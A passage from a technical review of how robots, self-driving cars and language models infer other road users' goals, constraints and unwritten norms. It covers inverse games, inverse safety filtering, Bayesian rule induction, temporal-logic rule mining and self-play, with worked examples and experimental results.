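The drivers' goals and the shared constraint therefore allow two outcomes. A convention, such as the driver going downhill giving way, can settle which one occurs. An observer who sees B wait once can't tell whether B was following such a convention or A got there first.

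Computers can solve these games fast enough for use while driving. *ALGAMES* (2021) reported taking 90 milliseconds to find an equilibrium for three self-driving cars merging on a freeway. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) explains that a robot can use the solution to predict what the others will do and to choose its own best response. The robot then solves the game again as the situation changes.

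In an inverse game, an observer takes the recorded trajectories of several agents and looks for goals or constraints that would make those trajectories an equilibrium.

### Turning trajectories into equations

Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, infer constraints in this way. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, as CF-KKT does for a single agent, but write them out for every agent in the recording. Leaving out the laws of motion and any constraints the observer already knows, the conditions for agent *i* are:

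$$\nabla_{i} J^i(\xi)+\lambda^i\,\nabla_{i}\, g^i(\xi,\theta)=0,\qquad g^i(\xi,\theta)\le 0,\qquad \lambda^i\ge 0,\qquad \lambda^i g^i(\xi,\theta)=0$$

Here ξ is the recorded trajectory of all the agents, Jⁱ is agent *i*'s cost, and gⁱ is its constraint, which the agent satisfies when gⁱ ≤ 0. The unknown part of the constraint, such as a minimum distance, is θ. The symbol ∇ᵢ measures how a quantity changes when only agent *i* slightly changes its path. The multiplier λⁱ measures how strongly the constraint restricts the agent, and it can be positive only when gⁱ = 0.

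Suppose a driver in a queue wants to stop at the 10-metre mark, and his cost is the square of his distance from it. The car ahead is standing at 8 metres, and he stops at 5. Moving forward would still reduce his cost at a rate of 10 per metre, so λ must be 10. Since λ is above zero, he must be at his limit, so his minimum gap is 3 metres, ignoring the lengths of the cars. If the car ahead had been at 20 metres, he would have stopped at his preferred mark and λ would have been zero. The recording would then show only that his minimum gap is 10 metres or less.

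The driver ahead also has goals and constraints, which give further equations. Zhang and colleagues look for values of θ that satisfy every agent's equations in every recording. In a simulation of three quadcopters, their method recovered the collision-avoidance constraints exactly. A single-agent method that treated two of the quadcopters as moving obstacles failed to recover the third one's constraint and wrongly classed its flight as suboptimal.

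The calculation took 0.03 seconds for two simulated agents with circular zones around them and 6.24 seconds for 100. Box-shaped zones are harder, because the software must also work out which side of the box is holding an agent back at each moment. With box-shaped zones, the calculation took 5.37 seconds for ten agents.

Several values of θ often fit the recordings, so Zhang and colleagues treat a plan as safe only if it satisfies the constraint for every value that fits. In the queue example, the minimum gap could be anything up to 10 metres, so only plans that keep at least 10 metres away are certain to respect it. The researchers prove that this approach never accepts an unsafe plan if the recorded agents were in equilibrium, the observer knows their costs, and the true constraint is one of the candidates. In one simulation, a plan based on a single best guess at the constraint was unsafe,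 while one that allowed for the uncertainty was safe.

They also prove that some constraints are impossible to learn from any number of demonstrations. If one limit always stops agents before they reach another, the looser limit has no effect on what they do. A driver who always leaves cyclists 1.5 metres because the law requires it will never reveal a private rule against coming within half a metre.

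An observer could instead read the distance agents keep from each other as a preference, since the ambiguity between rewards and constraints also arises in games. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one that learns a penalty for being close to others. Over 100 simulated demonstrations with different starting points and goals, plans based on the learned penalty broke the real constraint 36% of the time, while plans from their method never did.

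These simulations favoured the method because the researchers generated the demonstrations by solving the same kind of game that the method inverts, and chose situations in which the agents ran up against the unknown constraint. They also tested it on pairs of real wheeled robots. Because the robots' movements did not match the equations perfectly, the software searched for the constraint that left the smallest mismatch. It recovered box-shaped zones less accurately than in simulation, but the robots' plans were still safe because they allowed for the remaining uncertainty.

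### Inverse safety filtering

*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that lets robots infer each other's constraints while they are moving. It uses the safety filter, a controller that changes an intended action as little as possible to keep a safety condition true. If an observer knows what a robot intended and sees what it did instead, the difference can reveal what the robot was avoiding. In the paper's running example, two robots are carrying furniture, and only one of them knows about an obstacle in the way.

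For a circular obstacle, the filter uses a safety margin *h*:

$$h(s,\theta)=\lVert s-\theta\rVert^2-r^2$$

Here *s* is the robot's position, θ is the centre of the obstacle and *r* is the safety radius. The margin is zero at the edge of the circle and positive outside it. At each step, the filter picks the control closest to the intended one that satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1},\theta)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t,\theta)$$

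The decay rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of its margin the robot can use up in one step. A lower value makes the robot slow down earlier.

Suppose a robot on a line is at 0 and intends to reach 1 in the next step. An obstacle is at 3, the safety radius is 1, and the decay rate is 0.5. The robot's margin at 0 is 3² − 1 = 8, so its margin after the step must be at least 4. At 1 the margin would be only 2² − 1 = 3. The furthest the robot can go is 3 − √5, or about 0.764, so the filter stops it there.

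Now suppose an observer knows the robot's intention, safety radius and decay rate but not where the obstacle is. The robot stopped short of 1, so the obstacle must be ahead. Let *d* be the distance from 0.764 to its centre. The filter intervened, which means that the robot used up exactly half its margin:

$$d^2-1=0.5\left((d+0.764)^2-1\right)$$

This simplifies to the quadratic 0.5*d*² − 0.764*d* − 0.792 = 0. Its positive solution is *d* = 2.236, so the obstacle is at 0.764 + 2.236 = 3. The negative solution would put the obstacle behind the robot, where it could not have caused the filter to hold the robot back.

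In two dimensions, the direction in which the filter changed the robot's movement gives the line the obstacle lies on, and a similar quadratic gives the distance. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this quadratic always has exactly one positive solution.

They give three conditions that are enough to identify a constraint from a single observation:

- The constraint must be active, meaning that it changed what the robot did.
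- The robot's controls must be able to move it in at least as many independent directions as the constraint has unknown numbers. An obstacle on a flat floor has two unknown coordinates, so a robot that can only speed up or slow down along a line does not satisfy this.
- Changing the unknown numbers must change the direction in which the constraint pushes the robot, in enough independent ways. Circular obstacles always satisfy this.

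Robots that work together often have to keep a certain distance apart as well as avoid obstacles. A robot that swerves may be avoiding an obstacle, staying close to its partner, or both. When both constraints are active, there is one equation too few for a unique answer. The software therefore starts from the answer it would get if there were only an obstacle, and searches for a nearby solution that also accounts for the partner. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this search converges under certain conditions. Convergence doesn't guarantee that the search finds the real obstacle, but in their test it did so from most starting guesses.

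### Taking turns

The method also requires the robots to take turns. At each step, one robot demonstrates by acting on everything it knows, while the others act only on what the whole team knows. Every robot must know whose turn it is. Otherwise, several might swerve at once around obstacles that only they know about, and none could predict where the others would be next.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the team stays safe if it starts far enough from the obstacles. The demonstrating robot widens its safety radius by the greatest distance allowed between teammates. If obstacles need a clearance of 1 metre and the robots stay within 2 metres of each other, the demonstrator keeps 3 metres away, so its teammates can't come closer than 1 metre. This holds even before the teammates have inferred where the obstacle is.

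### Tests in simulation and on quadruped robots

Nguyen and colleagues compared their equations with input matching in 100 simulated runs, where teams of two robots had to get past two or three randomly placed obstacles. Input matching tries obstacle positions until the filter's output resembles what the other robot did. They also compared their filter with one that acts only when the robot would otherwise enter the circle.

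| Filter | Inference method | Average collisions | Average false obstacles | Real obstacles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the approach | Equations | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Slows the approach | Input matching | 0.4 | 7.4 | 80% |
| Acts only at the edge | Equations | 5.6 | 0 | 19% |
| Acts only at the edge | Input matching | 6.7 | 0 | 0% |

The choice of filter mattered more than the inference method for avoiding collisions. In the worked example, a filter that acts only at the edge would let the robot travel to 2 before intervening, and an observer would have nothing to learn from until then. In the simulations, the other robot had often hit the obstacle before this kind of filter intervened. Slowing down early makes a robot safer and gives its partner an earlier warning.

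Input matching produced many false constraints but few collisions, so the robots were mostly safe even when their inferences were wrong. Similarly, the equations missed a tenth of the real obstacles, but the average number of collisions was only 0.1.

The researchers then connected two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots with a rope. Only the rear robot knew where the obstacles were. A motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions, and each robot could directly observe the other's filtered action. In one test they walked around a circular object, and in another they went through a gap between two walls. Both times, the front robot inferred the obstacles from the rear robot's movements early enough to avoid them.

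### Would this work with human drivers?

A robot's teammate can calculate what the robot intended because they share a goal and a planner, but a driver's intended action is usually hidden. In the one-dimensional example, a rough estimate of the intended action is enough, because only the direction of the correction enters the calculation. The observer would get the same answer if the robot had intended to reach 0.9 or 2. But if the robot had meant to stop at 0.764, the observer would infer an obstacle at 3 that doesn't exist. An observer could infer a false constraint in the same way from a driver who slows down to look for a parking space.

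In two dimensions, small errors about the robot's intention matter much more. If the observer thinks the robot was heading for a point 0.1 to the left of its real target, the calculation puts the obstacle almost 0.9 away from its true position, mostly to the left. This happens because the filter's correction was small, so a slight error in the intended position considerably changes the correction's calculated direction.

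The observer must also know how cautious the other agent is. If the observer assumed a decay rate of 0.2 instead of 0.5, it would infer from the same movement that the obstacle was at about 7.4 instead of 3. A person watching a driver slow down faces a similar problem, because a cautious driver may react to a distant hazard just as a bolder driver reacts to a near one. People also don't necessarily brake according to a fixed formula.

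Constraints sometimes affect what drivers do, but an observer may not be able to tell when. If the robot had intended to go only to 0.5, the filter would not have changed its movement, and an obstacle anywhere beyond about 2.2 would have been consistent with what it did. In some tests, Nguyen and colleagues also gave the robots a maximum speed, and in the simulations with several teams they switched off inference whenever this limit was active. A car on a road has many such limits, including the speed limit and the car in front.

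Human drivers don't agree to take turns revealing what they know. Even at an all-way stop, where they take turns to go, a waiting driver can react to a cyclist nobody else has seen. Inverse safety filtering therefore suits teams of robots with compatible software, perhaps including some warehouse fleets, much better than it suits mixed traffic. To use it on a human driver, a car would need a separate model of the driver's intentions and caution, and would have to consider many possible obstacles instead of calculating one.

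### When agents misunderstand each other

Most inverse game methods assume that the agents know each other's goals and only the observer doesn't. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) drop this assumption in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*. In their model, each agent has its own goal and a belief about the other's goal, which may be wrong. Each agent computes an equilibrium of the game it believes it is playing and carries out its own part. The observer therefore sees a combination of actions from different imagined games, which may not be an equilibrium of any single one.

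In one example, two cars are side by side on a two-lane road. Both want to be in the same lane, and they must stay at least 2 metres apart. If each knows which lane the other wants, the lane change works. If each is wrong about this, they can get stuck next to each other. An observer who assumes that each knows which lane the other wants may then conclude that both want to stay where they are.

Khan and colleagues ran 64 simulations of 15 seconds each with different combinations of beliefs. Large errors in these beliefs often led to deadlock. When the errors were smaller, the cars usually changed lanes eventually, sometimes after an initial deadlock and sometimes with an aggressive manoeuvre.

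They then tried to infer the cars' goals and beliefs from noisy measurements of their positions. A standard inverse game, which they call level-1 inference, eventually found the cars' goals but could not represent their beliefs about each other. Level-2 inference, which includes those beliefs, at first wrongly attributed the deadlock to each car believing that the other was aiming for the middle of the road. The software had started from that guess, and it fitted the early data.

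Once the second car began to change lanes, the software quickly found the correct value for that car's belief about the first. Its estimate of the first car's belief moved toward the true value but never fully reached it. By then the cars had moved apart, and the first car's belief no longer affected how it drove. As with constraints, an observer can only learn about a belief that affects behaviour.

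Although these experiments were about goals, mistaken beliefs about constraints could cause similar problems. Two drivers at a narrow gap may both wait because each wrongly thinks the other never gives way. An observer who ignores their beliefs could conclude that both drivers always give way, and a car that relied on this false constraint might pull out in front of one of them. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from situations in which the drivers' beliefs differ, which a single deadlock doesn't provide.

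### When everyone is learning at once

Khan and colleagues' simulations used fixed beliefs, but real road users update theirs as they watch each other. In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, Soltanian and Zhang (2025) studied interactions in which both agents are learning. Many existing methods treat the other agent as an expert who already knows the observer's goals. If that agent doesn't know them, the observer will misread its behaviour.

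Suppose a car's acceleration equals its own boldness minus the boldness it expects from the other car. Car A's boldness is 2 and car B's is 3, but B thinks A's is 4. B's acceleration is then 3 − 4 = −1, so it slows down. If A assumes B knows that A's boldness is 2, A will conclude that B's is only 1, because 1 − 2 = −1. A may then pull out, expecting B to hold back. Meanwhile, B may notice that A is less bold than it thought and speed up.

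Soltanian and Zhang's method, N-PACE, avoids this by having each agent also estimate what the other currently believes about it. If A knows that B expects a boldness of 4, it can correctly infer that B's own boldness is 3. Both estimates change after every action. Agent *i* updates its estimate of agent *j*'s parameter, θ̂ʲ, as follows:

$$\hat\theta^{j}_{t+1}=\hat\theta^{j}_{t}-\alpha\left(\pi^j(s_t;\hat\theta^j_t,\hat\theta^i_t)-a^j_t\right)\frac{\partial \pi^j}{\partial\hat\theta^{j}_t}$$

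The bracketed term is the difference between the action that agent *i* predicted and the action aʲ that *j* took. The derivative shows how the prediction depends on the estimate, and α sets the size of each adjustment. A method that treats *j* as an expert would calculate the prediction with agent *i*'s true parameter. N-PACE instead uses θ̂ⁱ, *j*'s current belief about that parameter.

In the final version of the paper, Soltanian and Zhang (2026) simulated two cars crossing an intersection, each with a randomly chosen level of aggressiveness that the other didn't know. They repeated this 300 times for each method:

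| What each car does | Collisions in 300 runs | Average crossing time (seconds) | Average control effort (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the other's aggressiveness | 0 | 1.497 | 5.00 |
| Assumes the other already knows its own | 13 | 1.593 | 4.92 |
| Uses N-PACE | 4 | 1.599 | 4.86 |
| Uses N-PACE and signals its intentions | 0 | 1.499 | 5.44 |
| Prepares for the worst case | 2 | 1.651 | 6.23 |

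N-PACE reduced collisions by about two thirds but didn't prevent them all, because a car may still need to act before it has learned enough. Preparing for the worst case without inference led to 2 collisions, compared with 4 for N-PACE, but that difference is too small to show which method is safer. Cars that prepared for the worst case took longer to cross and accelerated or braked harder than those using N-PACE.

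Signalling penalises a car when the other car has the wrong idea about it. The car therefore adjusts its speed partly to make its intentions clear, somewhat like a driver who slows down early to show that he is giving way. There was one collision with a weak penalty and none with either of two stronger ones. These cars also crossed faster than with any other method except full knowledge, though they accelerated or braked harder than with N-PACE alone. Still, 300 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1%, which would be far too high for a real intersection.

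N-PACE relies on knowledge of the other agent's starting beliefs and how it learns. In a lane-merging simulation, Soltanian and Zhang gave the cars wrong assumptions about both. The estimates still converged in all 50 runs with errors of up to 70% in the assumed starting beliefs, but began to diverge with larger errors. They also converged in another 50 runs with errors of up to 55% in the assumed initial uncertainty, which affects how fast an agent learns.

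Both agents were simulated in all of these tests, and the safe distance between the cars was fixed in advance, so N-PACE had to infer only how aggressive the other driver was. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that an agent may not know how a human partner learns, and suggest inferring this from data on how people respond. The tests also didn't include a driver who isn't learning because he hasn't noticed the other car.

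## Learning norms as explicit rules

The methods described so far produce numbers, such as a minimum gap, a level of aggressiveness or a neural network's score for an action. An engineer who wants to know why a car waited at a green light won't find the reason in a list of network weights. A rule such as "let one oncoming car turn left before you go" is easier to work with because the engineer can read it, correct it if local drivers actually let two cars through, and add an exception for 40th Street and Penn Avenue, where left-turners have their own green arrow. *ADRD* (2025), which covers driving rules that language models write as code, also describes explicit rules as easy to interpret and modify.

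However, software can learn only the rules it has the vocabulary to express. For example, software with no term for a wave could at best learn a version of the Pittsburgh left that leaves out the invitation.

### Bayesian rule induction

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) give agents a list of possible rules, and the agents infer from others' behaviour which ones are in force. The simulated world is an orchard, not a road. Agents collect apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and one of three roles, such as cleaner or farmer.

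Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition forbids an action that has a certain effect, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. On a narrow road, "do not enter the gap while another car is in it" would be a prohibition, and "thank a driver who lets you through before you have passed" would be an obligation. Combining conditions like these with different numerical thresholds produced 68 candidate rules.

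A newcomer assumes that everyone else already knows the rules and plans to obey them while pursuing their own interests. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this may be false, since other agents may be guessing too. But the assumption means the newcomer doesn't have to estimate what everyone believes about everyone else, which N-PACE has to do even for two cars. A prompt in *Reading the Room* (2026) makes the same assumption when it asks a language model to infer a hidden norm from agents who know it.

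The newcomer then needs to know how likely each action would be if a rule held. Its model of the other agents assigns every action a value *Q*, which includes a penalty for breaking the rule, and the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q. Suppose a driver at a green light can either wait for a left-turner or go, and without a rule the two are equally attractive, so each has a probability of 0.5. If a rule in favour of waiting lowers the value of going by 2.2, the probability of waiting rises to 0.9.

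Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a belief. It is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that the rule exists divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{rule})}{P(\text{action}\mid\text{no rule})}$$

If the newcomer starts with a belief of 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9. Each driver who waits multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After five such drivers the odds are 1.8⁵/9, or about 2.1, which is a belief of about 0.68. Then a sixth driver goes. The probability of going is 0.5 without the rule and 0.1 with it, so the odds fall by a factor of five to 0.42, and the belief falls to about 0.30. Three more drivers would have to wait before the belief rose above 0.68 again.

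In Scobee and Sastry's method, the sixth driver's action would have ruled out the constraint. Here it only makes the constraint less likely, which suits norms that people sometimes break. A car going straight might sensibly pause even at a belief of 0.30, because pausing delays it by only a second or two. Even at 0.68, a car turning left shouldn't rely on the oncoming driver to wait. Without the rule, that driver goes half the time, so the car would be wrong about one time in six even if everyone obeyed the rule where it exists.

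With 68 candidate rules, there are 2⁶⁸ possible combinations, far too many to check. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents therefore update their belief in each rule separately, as if it were the only one. This is fast, but behavior that one rule already explains still counts as evidence for other rules. If drivers at a junction wait because pedestrians are still crossing, each wait also strengthens the agents' belief that drivers wait for left-turners.

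To act on its beliefs, an agent can obey every rule whose probability is above a threshold. Alternatively, it can sample a set of rules according to their probabilities, follow them for a few steps, and then sample again. It normally plans to maximize its reward minus penalties for any prohibitions it would break. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting reward and heads for the obligation's goal, while still respecting the prohibitions. If it has several obligations, it handles them in the order they arose.

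### What the orchard agents learned

In the first experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions. The researchers counted a rule as accepted once the newcomer's belief in it reached 0.95:

| Steps observed | Share of real rules accepted | Share of accepted rules that were real |
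|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

The newcomer missed fewer rules the longer it watched, but by the end about two thirds of the rules it accepted were false. Some were near-duplicates of real rules with a different threshold, and others described situations that never came up. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. A car that learned on streets where crews always clear the ice could similarly conclude that driving on ice is forbidden.

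The newcomer also had trouble learning the rule that the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to obey it, and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer's average belief in this rule was only 0.4, because its model did not distinguish failing to keep a rule from not having one. In the same way, a driver who means to let someone merge but can't brake in time would look like a driver who has no such rule.

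Another experiment tested whether rules would persist as the agents who knew them died. Six agents had limited lifespans, and a newcomer with almost no belief in any rule replaced each one that died. A prohibition against eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Every agent had to obey it all the time, so a newcomer could learn it from the other five.

Obligations disappeared, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each applied to a single role, so a newcomer in that role had only one other agent to copy. Every ten steps, the agents also redrew the rules they followed, and they often dropped an obligation before completing it. Others then saw less evidence of the obligation and became less likely to follow it, until everyone had forgotten it. Like these obligations, many traffic courtesies apply to a few drivers at particular moments, so a newcomer may rarely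 see them.

Three agents who started without any rules also came to agree on some, even though breaking them wasn't punished. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence that the rules did exist. Many of the resulting rules served no purpose. The same could happen among self-driving cars that learn from one another, because each might mistake the others' guesses for local custom. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), on norms in groups of language models, cautions that different social processes can produce similar behaviour, so convergence doesn't by itself show that a norm exists.

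### Language models as newcomers

A language model can put a suspected norm into its own words, so it doesn't need a list of candidates. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how well this works by placing a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where 5 to 9 other agents follow a hidden norm. It uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door, so that models can't rely on customs they already know. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X appears on it, visible to everyone.

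After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks using only its final written statement of the norm. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven language models tested, finished the task without a violation 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% when given the norm, so most of its failures came from failing to infer the norm. The best human performance on each of 25 norms averaged 88%.

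The models' statements of the norm improved most after the models broke it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others obey it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It saw other agents move that close 173 times without a penalty, but gave up the belief only after it received a penalty that didn't fit the belief. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer, by contrast, learned entirely from watching. A car is unsafe if it has to break a norm to learn it, even if it ends up stating the norm correctly.

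Li and colleagues then trained a smaller model on some norms and tested it on others of the same kind. The best training raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. The setting was also easier than a road in one respect, because a red X is immediate and unambiguous, while a driver who hears a horn may not know who sounded it or why.

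### Rules about time

Many driving rules depend on the order of events, which temporal logic can express. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, a driver overtaking a cyclist might follow this rule:

$$\square\,\big(\text{overtaking}\rightarrow(\text{gap}>1.5\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{passed})\big)$$

The square means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and U means "until". The formula means that whenever the driver is overtaking, the gap must stay above 1.5 metres until the car has passed the cyclist. "Until" also requires the pass to happen eventually, so a driver who gives up and drops back would break the rule as written. An engineer can spot and correct this kind of mistake in a formula.

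*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) splits each rule into a premise, which specifies when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which specifies what the driver must do. Exceptions go into the premise, so a rule's scope can change without changing the required behaviour. In an example from *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023), a car that enters a construction zone must keep its speed down until it leaves.

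People wrote those formulas, whereas rule mining searches for formulas that fit recorded behaviour. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) was an early attempt to do this for agents whose actions have uncertain results. The search usually needs a measure of how well a recording satisfies a formula. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, provides one called robustness. If the gaps during an overtaking manoeuvre are 2.0, 1.7 and 1.9 metres, the rule "always above 1.5" has a robustness of 0.2, the smallest margin above 1.5 metres. A negative robustness means the driver broke the rule.

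In *Mining Road Traffic Rules with Signal Temporal Logic and Grammar-Based Genetic Programming*, Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi (2021) applied this to recordings of 5,678 vehicles on a busy Californian freeway. They described each vehicle by its speed and its distance from the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions, and cut the recordings into 20-second pieces. Nobody had labelled any of the driving as good or bad.

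Their program started with 500 random formulas. In each of 50 rounds, it altered some, combined parts of others and kept the best. To keep the formulas readable, it limited how deeply they could nest "since" and similar operators. A formula scored well if its robustness was close to zero on average, whether positive or negative. Without this requirement, the program could have chosen a trivially true formula, such as that every car drives below 1,000 km/h.

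One of the resulting formulas, converted to metric units, requires a driver to stay below about 42 km/h, keep more than 7.7 metres from the car in front, stay within 21 metres of the car alongside and keep at least 32 metres from a car diagonally behind. Pigozzi and colleagues observe that the formulas closely match what a car in dense traffic would do. They are good descriptions but hardly norms, because drivers don't feel obliged to stay within 21 metres of a car alongside, and they stay below 42 km/h in a jam because they have no choice. The method has no nominal model, so it can't separate what drivers refuse to do from what they can't do.

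The scoring also favours rules that describe typical behaviour over rules that describe limits. Suppose three drivers leave gaps of 8, 10 and 12 metres. The rule "at least 10" differs from their gaps by 2, 0 and 2 metres, an average of 1.3. The rule "at least 8", which nobody broke, differs by 0, 2 and 4, an average of 2. The program would choose the rule with 10, even though one of the three drivers broke it. In the freeway data, robustness was spread evenly on both sides of zero, as expected from this scoring. A car that used such a formula to predict the smallest gap another driver would accept could be badly wrong.

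Labelled violations make rules easier to learn. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) used simulated driving data in which they knew when a safety rule had been broken, and learned short formulas that use sensor observations to warn of a violation. This method suits known dangers better than unwritten customs, because someone must already know what counts as a violation to label it.

### Rules that language models propose

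Language models can already translate written traffic law into temporal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a system that does this for German traffic regulations. Unwritten rules have no text to translate, so the model has to learn them from recordings.

*SVBRD-LLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 data from traffic videos in an area where Waymo operates and asked how self-driving cars behaved differently from human drivers. GPT-5 proposed 26 rules, each with a description, a test that software can apply and the context in which it holds. The software then tried each rule on other vehicles and returned the rule's errors to GPT-5, which could adjust the threshold, narrow the context or drop the rule. The remaining 20 rules identified self-driving cars with 90% accuracy.

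This procedure checks proposals against new data and gives every rule a scope, which would both be useful for learning norms. But the rules describe differences in style, such as smoother acceleration, and a rule can identify self-driving cars without constraining anyone. The method might also hide a custom like the Pittsburgh left. Because the cameras couldn't see the colour of the traffic lights, the software inferred a red light when the first car in a lane stood still at the line for long enough. If a driver waited at a green light to let an oncoming car turn left, the software could record the light as red.

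Language models also make formal mistakes. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) had eight model variants revise a rule for keeping a car in its lane. Experts checked the revisions for limits outside the possible range and for quantities that the car doesn't measure. Such checks can show that a rule makes sense, but they can't show that any driver follows it.

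### Rules that emerge from traffic flow

Some rules may exist because traffic works better with them, so they could emerge in a simulation that uses no observations of people. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. The reward had no terms for lanes, traffic lights or right of way.

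Seven familiar behaviours appeared among the simulated cars, including stopping at signals, keeping to lanes, leaving a safe distance and slowing down for pedestrians. At a junction copied from a real one, the car that arrived first left first about 85% of the time. The simulated cars kept enough distance to slow down safely 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in recordings.

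Crowding and imperfect sensors encouraged these rules. When there were only a few cars, they circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, but larger numbers formed lanes and obeyed the lights. Cars with perfect sensors could cross safely on red, while cars that lost a quarter or half of their sensor readings relied more on lanes. Cars that lost three quarters of their readings learned poorly.

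These results help explain why traffic has rules, and they might also suggest which customs to look for. If the Pittsburgh left did arise because one waiting car can block a whole street, simulated cars on such streets might develop it too. But they might just as easily develop it in a simulation of a city with similar streets where real drivers don't do it.

The simulated cars developed their own conventions, which need not match people's. They could sense which of three states a traffic light was in, but the states had no colours or preset meanings, so the researchers had to watch each trained group to find out which state had come to mean "stop". On a simulated highway, the faster cars gathered on the right, the opposite of the usual practice in countries that drive on the right. Both arrangements keep slow cars out of the way of fast ones, so the reward doesn't favour the one people use.

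### Choosing between equally good conventions

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) studies this problem directly. In self-play, agents learn by interacting with copies of themselves or with other agents in training. Ten agents moved around a grid, each earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well within their own group, but an agent from a left-hand group did badly when it joined a right-hand one.

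The remedy was to add a few observations of the group that the agent would join. During training, the agent looks for a policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{reward})+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Here *D* is the set of observations, each a situation *s* and the action *a* that someone took in it. The second term grows as the agent becomes more likely to take the observed actions in the same situations, and λ sets the term's weight. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for training to result in driving on the correct side of the road. An agent that only imitated the same 20 observations drove badly because the observations covered so few situations.

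Such a small amount of data is enough because self-play teaches the agents to drive, and the observations only have to settle which side of the road to use. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that the observations enlarge the range of starting points from which training reaches the existing convention. Other conventions have many more than two options. In a second game, a speaker had to refer to three landmarks using any of 20 symbols, which allows at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages.

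Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the existing group has settled on a stable convention, in which nobody would gain by acting differently. If half the drivers at a junction expect the left-turner to go first and half don't, there is no single convention to find, and a few observations could support either expectation.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, took the idea to realistic roads. They first trained a simple imitator on 30 minutes of human driving, then trained cars through the equivalent of about 63 years of self-play, with a penalty for straying from what the imitator would do. They tested the result in 10,000 new scenes among recorded human traffic:

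| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |

Cars trained with the human data also kept longer distances, cut in less and gave way more often at junctions, but they still caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time in the 200 hardest scenes. In some tests the other drivers were recorded and couldn't react to the car, and in others they were simulated, so Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

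Thirty minutes of data is about 200 nine-second clips. That may be enough to teach a car how people generally drive, but a custom specific to one city might not appear in any of them. The trained driving model is again a neural network, with 650,000 parameters and no written rules. An engineer would need recordings from the junction of 40th Street and Penn Avenue, or a separate rule, to teach it that the Pittsburgh left doesn't apply there.

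## Road traffic: what experiments have found

Most of the methods described so far were tested on simulated agents, or on recorded people who could not react. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, tested theirs on live participants. They had people play a simple crossing game, worked out what separated good crossings from bad ones, and used the results to guide software that then played against new people. Other recent studies have looked at how people drive around automated cars. There, people treat a car differently once they know how it behaves, a difficulty that the game avoids.

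### A crossing game

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing designed a game for two players, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. The two approach the same point along straight paths at right angles. Players can speed up, slow down or hold their speed, but they can't swerve or signal. The vehicle moves twice as fast as the pedestrian and starts twice as far away, so on average neither has a head start.

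Both players begin with 50 points. They lose about 17 points per second for changing speed until those 50 are gone, and whoever crosses first earns another 50. If they collide, both lose all their points, and the vehicle's player receives −100 and the pedestrian's player −150.

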